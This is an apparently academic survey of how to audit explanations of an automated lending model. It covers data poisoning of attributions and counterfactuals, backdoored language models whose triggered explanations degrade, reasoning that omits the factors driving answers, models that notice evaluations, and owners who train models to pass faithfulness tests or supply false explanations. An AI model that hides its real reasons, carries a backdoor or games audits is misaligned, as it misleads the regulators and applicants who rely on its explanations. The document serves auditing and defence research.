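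Poisoning can also change a model's explanations even when the attacker isn't targeting them. In simulated swarms of agents, *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) found that SHAP values changed significantly as the poisoned share of the data rose above 10%. At 40%, the model's performance had fallen to 63%. The paper recommends using such shifts to detect poisoning, but this requires a clean model for comparison, which a regulator would rarely have.

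Some attribution methods score the contributors of training data rather than the input features. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that an attacker can consistently steer these scores without reducing the model's accuracy. This could mislead a lender about which broker's records are valuable, but the scores do not explain why the lender refused an applicant.

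### Counterfactual explanations

The most extensive evidence concerns counterfactual explanations. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied how much a person would need to change to get a better decision (the "cost of recourse"). They added poisoned records to datasets on loans, diabetes and crime rates, trained three kinds of classifier on each, and produced counterfactuals by four methods, for a total of 36 combinations. Their poisoner could query a model and obtain counterfactuals but did not need to know the weights.

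The table shows how much the median cost of recourse rose on the German Credit loan dataset. The percentages are the poisoning levels at which Artelt and colleagues report results for each method. Nearest neighbour returns the most similar past case that got the better decision, and DiCE returns a varied set of counterfactuals. The other two methods favour plausible counterfactuals.

| Classifier | Nearest neighbour (10%) | DiCE (10%) | Prototypes (20%) | FACE (40%) |
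|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.94 | 7.59 | 8.33 | −0.91 |
| Random forest | 3.56 | 4.90 | 6.05 | 2.35 |
| Neural network | 1.06 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 2.36 |

These figures are sums of changes over seven numerical features, so they show the direction of the effect better than its practical size. Across all three datasets, the cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved FACE. Artelt and colleagues suggest that preferring plausible counterfactuals may make a method more stable.

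They also poisoned only one protected group's data, to widen the difference between two groups' costs. The difference grew in 35 of 36 combinations, though mostly by less. Three of the four methods needed 40% or 50% poisoning for this, probably because the groups overlap so much that affecting one without the other is hard.

Artelt and colleagues call the amounts of poisoning relatively small. For the loan data, 10% is roughly 80 records, which a broker could easily supply but a single borrower could not. Accuracy also fell as the poisoned share grew, most sharply when the poisoning targeted everyone. A lender might notice the drop but could have trouble finding the cause. Two standard outlier detectors both found fewer of the poisoned records than random guessing did.

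The counterfactuals in this study could be correct, because the poisoned records changed the model and the explanations described the changed model. Suppose a broker's false records raise the lender's required score from 40 to 44. The refused applicant from the first section, who scored 30, would now need 17,500 euros more income instead of 12,500. An auditor who checks this explanation against the model will find it true.

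The auditor could still notice the change in the decisions, because the lender now refuses people who score between 40 and 44. The poisoner changes the explanation by changing decisions about real applicants, whereas an owner who controls training can change the explanation without changing those decisions. The change in decisions may be small if the poisoner targets only one person. Artelt and colleagues prove that when a classifier copies the decision on the most similar past case, a single added record can increase how much one person must change to get a favorable decision.

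### Training data and reference data

Many explanation methods average over a second dataset, called reference data, such as SHAP's comparison group. Someone who alters the reference data can change the explanation without changing the model, but they need access to the explanation step, which a supplier of training data does not normally have.

Surveys often use the term "data poisoning" for both kinds of tampering. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish the two in their notation but give them the same name. They apply it to five experiments on explanations, but four of these changed data without changing the model. Only the fifth, by Zhang and colleagues, is evidence about poisoned training data, so counting all five would greatly overstate how much is known.

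One of the four is by Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies and the rest of the data stay the same. The researchers made the plot misrepresent the feature's effect by altering the data used to compute that average. Artelt and colleagues nevertheless describe this line of work as perturbing the training data, and object that it may require changing every training example.

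Suppose a lender's model subtracts 10 points from members of group b who owe more than 20,000 euros and otherwise ignores group membership. If 30% of applicants owe that much, changing everyone's group from a to b lowers the average score by 3 points. If the lender instead computes this average over a file in which only 5% owe that much, the effect shrinks to half a point, even though the model, its decisions and the formula for the explanation are unchanged.

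An auditor can prevent manipulation of the reference data by supplying its own, but this does not help against poisoned training data, which change the model itself. If the lender draws its reference group from its training data, a broker's false records can affect the explanation by changing both the model and the reference group's average. The lender can prevent the second effect by collecting the reference data separately.

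### Turning a limit on examples into a guarantee

A developer who can't find the poisoned records can still limit the effect of each one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a defence that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' outputs by vote. An inserted record can affect only the model trained on its part. If 120 of 200 models vote to refuse an applicant, a poisoner must change at least 20 votes to produce a tie. So 19 inserted records cannot alter the decision, whatever they contain and whatever the poisoner knows.

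The same reasoning could apply to explanations. What follows is an illustration built on partition-based defences and not a published result. Suppose a lender trains k models on disjoint parts of its data, computes an attribution between −1 and 1 for each feature from each model, and reports the averages. One inserted record changes at most one model, and that model's attribution for a feature can move by at most 2, from one end of the range to the other. With r inserted records, the average therefore moves by at most

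2r/k

With 5 inserted records and 200 models, an average attribution can change by at most 10/200 = 0.05. If income has an average attribution of 0.30 and debt has 0.12, the five records could at most lower income's attribution to 0.25 and raise debt's to 0.17, so income would still rank first. The poisoner would need at least nine records for a tie to be possible.

SHAP values lie between −1 and 1 if the models output probabilities. If the lender bases its decisions on the average of these probabilities, averaging the models' SHAP values gives the correct SHAP value for the whole system, as long as every model uses the same reference group.

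The bound holds only if the lender assigns each record to a part based on that record alone. Otherwise one insertion could move other records into different parts and change many models. The lender must also fix each model's random seed in advance and keep the reference data out of the poisoner's reach. A poisoner who can alter existing records could move a record from one part to another, which affects two models and doubles the bound.

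Such a guarantee takes a lot of computation and data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that partition-based defences may require a developer to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for each prediction. They may also need thousands of times more data than a single model does. Explanations add further computation. If a method queries a single model 2,000 times to explain one decision, it would need 400,000 model evaluations with 200 models.

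No published certificate seems to limit how far poisoned training data can move an explanation. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies predictions against poisoning. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) certifies explanations, but against changes to inputs or to a model's weights. If a developer could also prove how far a given amount of poisoning can shift the weights, combining that proof with the 2022 result might certify explanations against poisoning. Baniecki and Biecek's survey listed data poisoning among the attacks that existing defences did not clearly address.

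A certificate of this kind would show only that the explanation is close to the one the same procedure would have produced from clean data, which may itself be unfaithful. It would protect the lender and the regulator against a broker. But to rely on it against the lender, the regulator would need proof that the lender had trained the models separately.

### A share or a number of examples

In the experiments above, researchers mostly express the limit on a poisoner as a share, such as 10% of records or 20% of clients, while the certificates for predictions assume a maximum number of poisoned examples. The difference matters when a dataset grows, because a fixed share then allows more poisoned examples. The table shows what the lender in the illustration would need to keep the bound at 0.05.

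| Limit on poisoned records | With 100,000 records in total | With 10 million records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 records | 200 models, 500 records each | 200 models, 50,000 records each |
| 0.1% of records | 4,000 models, 25 records each | 400,000 models, 25 records each |

Collecting more data helps if the poisoner can insert a fixed number of records, because each model then has more to learn from. It doesn't help if the poisoner controls a fixed share of the data, because the lender would have to train each model on 25 records however many it collected, and that is far too few for a useful credit model.

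Which limit is realistic depends on who poisons the data. A borrower who submits false documents can corrupt a few records, and that number doesn't grow with the lender's dataset. A broker who supplies a tenth of the data can corrupt that tenth, however large the dataset is.

Experiments at a single dataset size cannot show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. In 2025, researchers found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to implant a behaviour in language models of different sizes. That finding did not concern explanations, but it is a reason not to assume that a small poisoned share, such as 0.01% of a web-scale image collection, is harmless.

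An auditor should therefore ask both how many records each outside party could have altered and what share of the training data those records make up. If a supplier is large, the lender could put all of its records in the same part of the partition. With 20 suppliers and 20 models, one dishonest supplier could then move the average attribution by at most 2/20 = 0.1, however many records it sent. But each model would learn from only one supplier's borrowers and might judge other applicants badly.

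## When the explanation is text written by the model itself

Attributions and counterfactuals come from a procedure run on a model, but a language model can also write its own explanation. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model that reads each application, decides whether to grant the loan, and writes a reason, such as that the applicant's debts are high for their income. The same network produces the decision and the reason, and the lender can train it on both.

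Training gives the lender more direct control over text than over attributions. The lender had to change how its model scored some applicants, even if only made-up ones, to move an attribution from group membership to branch. It can keep group membership out of a written explanation by training the model on explanations that never mention it, without trying to change any decision.

The regulator also can't check a written explanation by recomputing it. Anyone who has the model can recompute SHAP values once the regulator has prescribed the settings and comparison group, but no formula determines the correct written explanation. Running the model again with the same input and random seed could confirm that it produces the same text, but not that the text is true.

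The regulator can still test what the sentence predicts. If high debts caused the refusal, lower debts should make approval more likely. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

### Reasoning, answers and summaries

If the lender asks the model for an explanation after it has answered, that explanation cannot have influenced the answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, because the model generates each word from all the text before it, but the answer may also depend on something the reasoning leaves out. Some providers show users only a summary of the reasoning.

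A model's reasoning and final answer can differ greatly in what they disclose. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint in the question influenced the answer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The researchers searched the reasoning and the answer for keywords related to the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
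|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read the reasoning as well. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports similar averages for 12 reasoning models, about 87.5% for the reasoning and 28.6% for the answers. Keyword matching counts a passing mention as an acknowledgement, so these figures probably overstate how often the text presented the hint as a reason.

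Outside auditors of the leading commercial models generally cannot see the raw reasoning. The table draws on the providers' developer documentation: Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, and Google's *Gemini thinking* with its Japanese version, *Gemini の思考*.

| Provider and model | Raw reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Never returned | Off by default; a different model writes it |
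| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not returned | Only on request; users may first have to verify their organisation |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Returned only in encrypted form | Optional, and sometimes empty |

Anthropic adds that several of its models may refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer. However, according to a Google guide that covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, developers can view "the full thinking process" in Google's own web tools. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight model, a feature its hosted models lack. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

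If the lender builds its service on a commercial model, it may be unable to read the model's raw reasoning. If it runs an open-weight model, it can read all the reasoning but decides what to pass on to the regulator. In both cases the regulator may have only the decision, an explanation written afterwards and perhaps a summary of the reasoning that it cannot compare with the original.

### Testing the text with queries

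The simplest test is to change a factor that the explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each decision occurs.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain a program containing a function that returns a random whole number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. A second language model investigated the error and proposed that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused it.

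| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 26 of 30 |
| a, b | 1 of 30 |

The error rate fell from 87% to 3%. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Further edits supported a broader claim, since the names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. An investigation of this kind uses 5 to 15 experiments and costs roughly $1–2. An outside model wrote the explanation in this example, but a regulator could test one supplied by the lender in the same way.

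An explanation can be true even if changing the factor it cites leaves the decision the same. The refused applicant from the first section scored 30 and needed 40. Cutting the applicant's debts by 5,000 euros would raise the score only to 35, so the lender would still refuse the loan even though debt counted against the applicant. The regulator should therefore try larger changes, or make the same change to many applications and see whether the approval rate changes.

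The regulator can also ask the model which change would reverse its decision, then submit the application with that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations this way. It also measures how close the edited text is to the original, because a complete rewrite would reveal little about why the model refused the application.

Factors that the explanation omits are harder to test, because someone has to think of them first. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a few sample inputs and suggest factors that might matter. For each factor, they created pairs of inputs meant to differ only in that factor. They reported a hidden influence if the factor shifted the tested model's decisions significantly but its written reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision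 changed.

Researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. In one test, they used two versions of each of 2,500 synthetic loan applications, identical except for a sentence giving the applicant a minority or majority religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one of those pairs, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one reply and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

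The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ, and checks whether more of them change in one direction than the other. Suppose 200 applications gained approval when the religion changed from majority to minority, and 110 lost it. If religion had no systematic effect, the difference between these counts would typically be around √310, or 18, but here it is 90, about five times as large.

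To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias without disclosing it, and the method detected the bias in 34 of 40 such cases. The method can miss an influence that the model's reasoning mentions but dismisses, because it treats dismissing a factor as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details in loan applications as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A regulator should test such a denial separately by varying the factor described as irrelevant. If the decision changes as a result, the explanation is wrong.

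### How often written explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues measured the faithfulness of explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, each pair was two real records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it.

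Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they close 6 of the 20 percentage points between 80% and 100%, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations helped on average. The average score was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

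Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these highly misleading.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

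Part of the shortfall comes from models answering inconsistently. Even a perfect predictor could have scored only 78% on Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 36%. The rates also come from models that newer releases have since surpassed.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. Scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, they fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The researchers see the drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But its small size also means that most of the benefit came from information another model could supply, so a regulator could get much of the same help from a model of its own choosing.

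### Judging explanations by reading them

A regulator that lacks the time for queries might read the explanations and reject the unconvincing ones. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how well people can do this. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right and thirty were wrong. A language model wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answers in a range of persuasive styles, and the researchers discarded the least convincing ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

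| Ratings | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Biology, medicine and health questions | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic questions | 3.95 | 4.98 |

Participants based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, and in those cases they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally. Across all ratings, they trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than right ones. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment did not measure how much trust the explanations added. The participants were members of the public, and a trained auditor might do better. Still, the results favour checking an explanation against the model's behaviour or independent knowledge over judging how well it reads.

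Poor explanations have sometimes exposed a manipulated model. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) studied models with a backdoor, meaning that they give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but to call any review containing the trigger word positive. They then collected the model's explanations for 100 ordinary reviews and 100 reviews with the trigger. GPT-4o rated the coherence of these explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.06 for ordinary reviews and 1.90 for triggered ones. About 17% of the explanations for triggered reviews named the trigger as the reason.

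This experiment compared explanations for triggered and ordinary inputs to the same backdoored model, and did not compare backdoored models with normal ones. A regulator that does not know the trigger would mostly see explanations for ordinary inputs, which were coherent. Explanations for triggered reviews may have been worse partly because the model had to justify a wrong answer. An owner who controls training could also train the model to write plausible explanations for triggered inputs, which this experiment did not do.

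### When the owner trains for the tests

An owner can also train a model on the query tests themselves. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful. The method creates pairs of inputs, scores the model's reasoning on one input by how well it predicts the answer to the other, and trains the model towards higher-scoring reasoning. Mayne and colleagues suggest that their own score could serve developers in the same way.

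Such training may bring real improvement. If the lender trains its model until the explanations pass a test on religion, the model must either cite religion when it affects a decision or stop letting it affect decisions. But the improvement may not extend to factors outside the test. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points on more general questions.

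Their own results are more encouraging. They trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models got better at this, and the improvement carried over to new behaviours and new sources of prompts. Training models to write open-ended explanations, which are closer to what a regulator receives, gave weaker and mixed results.

The owner's training does not invalidate what a test measures. If approvals shift with religion across thousands of paired applications, explanations that deny this are wrong. If approvals do not shift, the regulator learns only that a sentence about religion has little effect on average in applications like those. The model might still respond to a name that suggests a religion, or to a factor that nobody thought to test.

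If a lender is honest, its success on a random sample of factors is some evidence about the other factors. The evidence is much weaker if the lender knew which factors the regulator would try. The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the factors and the wording after the lender has fixed its model, and by building the pairs from realistic applications so that they do not stand out as tests. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised an evaluation. They also caution that an average score gives no assurance about the worst cases, and they leave open whether their results would hold for a model with an incentive to misreport its reasons.

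## How many queries it takes to check supplied explanations

A regulator can test one claimed influence on a lender's decision by changing that factor and repeating the query. To find out whether the lender's explanations are accurate in general, the regulator has to check many of them, and the amount of data it needs depends mainly on how many applicants each explanation covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved this dependence for explanations that consist of a simple rule and a region where the rule should hold.

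### From one explanation to a score for all of them

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant from the first section that its model refuses people who earn less than 35,000 euros and owe more than 10,000. The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". The Anchors method produces explanations of this kind. Gradients and LIME also fit the format if read as linear rules that hold within a ball around the applicant.

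The local loss, the measure of faithfulness introduced earlier, is the share of a region on which the rule and the model disagree. If 200 applicants in the regulator's sample fall in a region where the rule predicts rejection, and the model accepted 12 of them, the estimated local loss is 6%.

The regulator sets a threshold γ for unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more. The average local loss would be less useful, because an average of 5% could mean that every explanation is wrong about 5% of its region, or that one in ten is wrong about half of its region.

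Locality, written λ, is the smallest share of the data distribution that any one explanation's region covers. If the narrowest explanation covers one applicant in 100, λ is 0.01.

The auditor in this framework receives a random sample of applicants, the model's decisions about them and the lender's explanations. It does not choose the applicants. It may misjudge explanations whose local loss is within a proportion ε₁ of the threshold γ, and the share it reports may be wrong by up to ε₂. With γ = ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the auditor may misjudge explanations with a local loss between 9% and 11%, and the share it reports may be up to 5 percentage points too high or too low.

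### How the need for data grows

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing method that succeeds with a number of applicants of the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

if one ignores constants and logarithms. The method splits the sample in two. It tests the explanations given to applicants in one part, and uses the applicants in the other part to test them.

With the tolerances above, the auditor has to test roughly 1/ε₂² = 400 explanations. For each one, it must measure the local loss to within γε₁ = 0.01, which takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 applicants from the region. If the region covers only one applicant in 100, the auditor must collect a million applicants to find 10,000 in it. It can reuse the same million for all 400 explanations. With the constants and logarithms from the proof, and a 5% chance of failure, the auditor needs about 120 million applicants.

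These numbers are enough for success, but a cleverer auditor might manage with fewer. The lower bound limits how much fewer. For any auditing method and almost any data distribution, there is a model with explanations of locality λ on which the method fails at least a third of the time, if the number of applicants is at most

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and λ to be below ε₂², so it does not apply to the example with λ = 0.01. It also excludes data in which many people are identical, since a region around such a person could never be very small.

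An auditor with only a few applicants per region can't always get a good estimate by combining many rough ones. Suppose one model contradicts its explanations for 10% of the people in every region, while another does so for 20% of people in half of the regions and never in the rest. If the auditor can check only one person per region, one check in ten fails on average for both models. But with a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is zero for the first model and 50% for the second.

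Two checks per region would distinguish these models, because both checks fail 1% of the time in one case and 2% in the other. The proof instead uses pairs of models that the auditor can't tell apart until they have many people in a single region. The number needed grows as 1/ε, and collecting that many in any region takes close to 1/λ applicants.

### Accurate explanations that cover almost nobody

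Locality matters when accurate explanations cover only a small share of the data, as they must in an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg. The data lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius, and a new case is equally likely to fall on any of them. The model's output is yes on the inner and outer spheres and no on the middle one.

An explanation of a case on the outer sphere consists of a ball that contains the case and a linear rule, which has a flat boundary. A flat boundary cannot match the spheres in a ball large enough for them to curve, and a ball small enough for them to look flat contains very little of the data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that in d dimensions, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all data.

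The table shows what this means for the auditing method described above, with γ = ε₁ = 0.1 and without constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Applicants for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 810,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 197 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 11.6 trillion |

With 20 dimensions, the audit would need more than a thousand times as many applicants as there are people alive. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with images, because a heat map fits one picture so closely that the rule it implies would hardly work on any other. They base this on published examples and did not measure it.

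The lender also chooses the regions. If an explanation's region contains only the applicant, its local loss is zero because no other applicant can contradict it, and it reveals nothing beyond the decision. A regulator could require each explanation to cover a minimum share of applicants, but in a case like the three spheres, no accurate linear explanation would meet that requirement. Even when explanations cover many people, passing the check does not guarantee that they can be trusted.

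### Why tables with few features can be easier

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check Anchors explanations on tabular data with few features, because there the method looks for regions that cover as many cases as possible. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz had earlier applied Anchors to a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The region for one explanation covered 7,438 test records, and the explanation matched the model's output for 7,049 of them, or 95%. A stricter setting produced an explanation that covered 1,690 records and matched the model's output for 98% of them. Either sample is large enough to measure the local loss to within about 1 percentage point.

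Explanations are also easier to check when many cases share the same one. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the number of cases an auditor needs is roughly proportional to the number of distinct explanations. They tested this on the same census records using decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with 64 possible endings has 64 explanations, and the auditor needed very few records to check them. With 2,048 endings, the auditor needed 4,300 records to reach an estimate of 0.9, although the true value was 1. An auditor can't do this kind of check if every applicant receives a different explanation.

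Locality can also exaggerate the difficulty, because it is a minimum. A single applicant with an unusual explanation can make λ tiny even if everyone else's explanation covers thousands of people. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for explanations that, like Anchors, predict the same decision throughout a region. It bounds the data needed in terms of the size of the largest group of people none of whom falls in another's region. If that group has 50 members, at most 1% of applicants can have regions that cover less than 0.01% of the data, so an auditor who accepts a small average error can ignore them. But if the explanations divide the data into many small regions, the group is large and the auditor needs a lot of data. Bressan and colleagues therefore see their result as supporting the negative one.

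Worst-case bounds can also be far too pessimistic about ordinary models. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports an extreme case for computing explanations, not auditing them. On the census records, the theory required about 100 billion samples, but 1,000 were enough in practice. Nobody seems to have measured a similar gap for audits, and a dishonest lender could choose a model because it is hard to check.

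A regulator with black-box access can also choose its own queries, which the bounds do not account for. It could invent applicants who fall inside a region instead of waiting for a random sample to include them. By the calculation above, checking 400 explanations would then take 400 × 10,000 = 4 million queries, however small the regions were. But the local loss is measured on real applicants, so the regulator would have to know what real applicants in a tiny region look like. A lender might also recognise invented applicants and treat them differently.

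### Explanations that come without a region

SHAP values do not define the cases where they hold, so an auditor cannot test them by this method. Dasgupta and colleagues propose checking instead whether applicants with the same explanation receive the same decision. Exact SHAP values pass automatically, because they add up to the score. An auditor who did not know this would learn little from the census records, where almost no two people had identical values and the estimated rate of agreement was 0.02. When the researchers rounded the values coarsely, the estimate rose to 0.95. The check is easy to pass, since an explanation that only repeated the decision would also pass.

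*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) asks what a recipient could conclude from an explanation even if the owner computed it honestly and exactly. The paper calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the decision about the applicant did not already rule out. What it rules out depends on what the recipient knows about the model. SHAP values are informative if the model is a decision tree with a known maximum depth, but not if the tree can be arbitrarily deep.

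SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can therefore isolate each person on any finite list and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, for most counterfactuals, and for Anchors explanations that allow exceptions. These results hold even when the recipient collects any finite number of explanations. Two kinds of explanation remain informative for complex models: a region with no exceptions, and a counterfactual guaranteed to be the smallest change that reverses the decision.

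This standard is strict because it is based on what the recipient can rule out with certainty. A random sample can confirm that a rule holds for about 95% of a region, but the next few applicants could all be exceptions, so Günther and colleagues count such a rule as uninformative. They leave conclusions that are only very probable to future work. They propose telling recipients how complex the model is, but a regulator would then need a way to check that statement too.

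### How much honest explanations save

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs, if the auditor can rely on them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor checking whether a feature, such as sex, ever changes a model's decision. The auditor knows the type of model, chooses the queries, and receives a truthful decision and explanation for each. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in 1% of pairs, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one.

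For a linear model, one query is enough if the owner returns the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change that reverses the decision. This change moves each feature in proportion to its weight. In the lender's formula from the first section, the weights are 0.8 for income, −1 for debt and −5 for missed payments, and the refused applicant was 10 points short. The nearest counterfactual raises income by 0.30, lowers debt by 0.38 and lowers missed payments by 1.88, which is possible because the theory lets every feature take any numerical value. Group membership would also change if it had any weight in the formula, but it has none, so it stays the same.

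Other explanations help less reliably. A true Anchors explanation saves no queries if its region contains only cases the auditor could have predicted anyway. In experiments with more typical regions, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on the census data.

For decision trees, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the decision. The auditor checks whether the feature appears in that series. If it doesn't, the auditor changes the application so that it follows a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. The table shows that the average was much lower for trees up to 15 questions deep.

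| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these reductions in queries depend on the lender giving honest explanations. Suppose the lender secretly adds 10 points for members of group a, and the refused applicant belongs to group b. An honest counterfactual would now change the applicant's group from b to a. If the lender sends the old counterfactual instead, an auditor who relies on one query will wrongly conclude that group membership has no effect.

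The auditor would not detect the lie by sending the changed application to the model, because the old counterfactual still reverses the decision. It is false only because a smaller change would also reverse the decision, and the auditor would have to search for that change. Yadav and colleagues note that this search can be computationally hard for some types of model.

Verifying an Anchors explanation can take more queries than the explanation saves. Yadav and colleagues' formula requires about 18,400 cases from the region to confirm the claimed accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, while the random test needs about 300 pairs to find a feature that changes 1% of decisions. They therefore advise an auditor who suspects dishonesty to use the random test and ignore the explanations, which is close to the advice of Bordt and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues add that no query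 can reveal whether the owner takes both decisions and explanations from a different model.

### What one answer hides and pooled answers reveal

An applicant who receives one decision and one explanation is in a much weaker position than an auditor. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the applicant cannot detect a lie from a single explanation. Whatever the decision was, half of all rules that ignore group membership would have produced it, since for every such rule that refuses this applicant there is an opposite rule that accepts them. The owner can draw the explanation from one of the rules that match the decision, and it will fit everything the applicant can see.

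An auditor can expose a false explanation by getting a second decision. If a bouncer says he turned one guest away for wearing white shoes but then admits another guest in white shoes, the shoes were not the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they are identical in every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. A model has at least one such pair if and only if it uses the forbidden features.

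To see how hard the pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit loan data. They then replaced sensitive features in real profiles with values from other profiles and counted how often the decision changed.

| Features replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | about 1,700 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | about 200 |
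| All four sensitive features | 4.25% | about 106 |

The last column is calculated from the rates. The paper gives 2,555, 301 and 160 pairs, which correspond to a 99.9% chance. Stronger discrimination takes fewer pairs to find. If moving applicants from group b to group a raises their approval rate from 45% to 60% and never turns an approval into a refusal, 15% of pairs are incoherent, and 29 pairs are enough.

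A regulator with a limited number of queries must decide which factors to vary. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that if the auditor checks only the factors an explanation reports, whoever gives the explanation gains by leaving factors out. Setting aside a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes this incentive without increasing the total number of checks. The five language models tested did not reliably work out these incentives on their own, but they responded to them once the rules were explicit.

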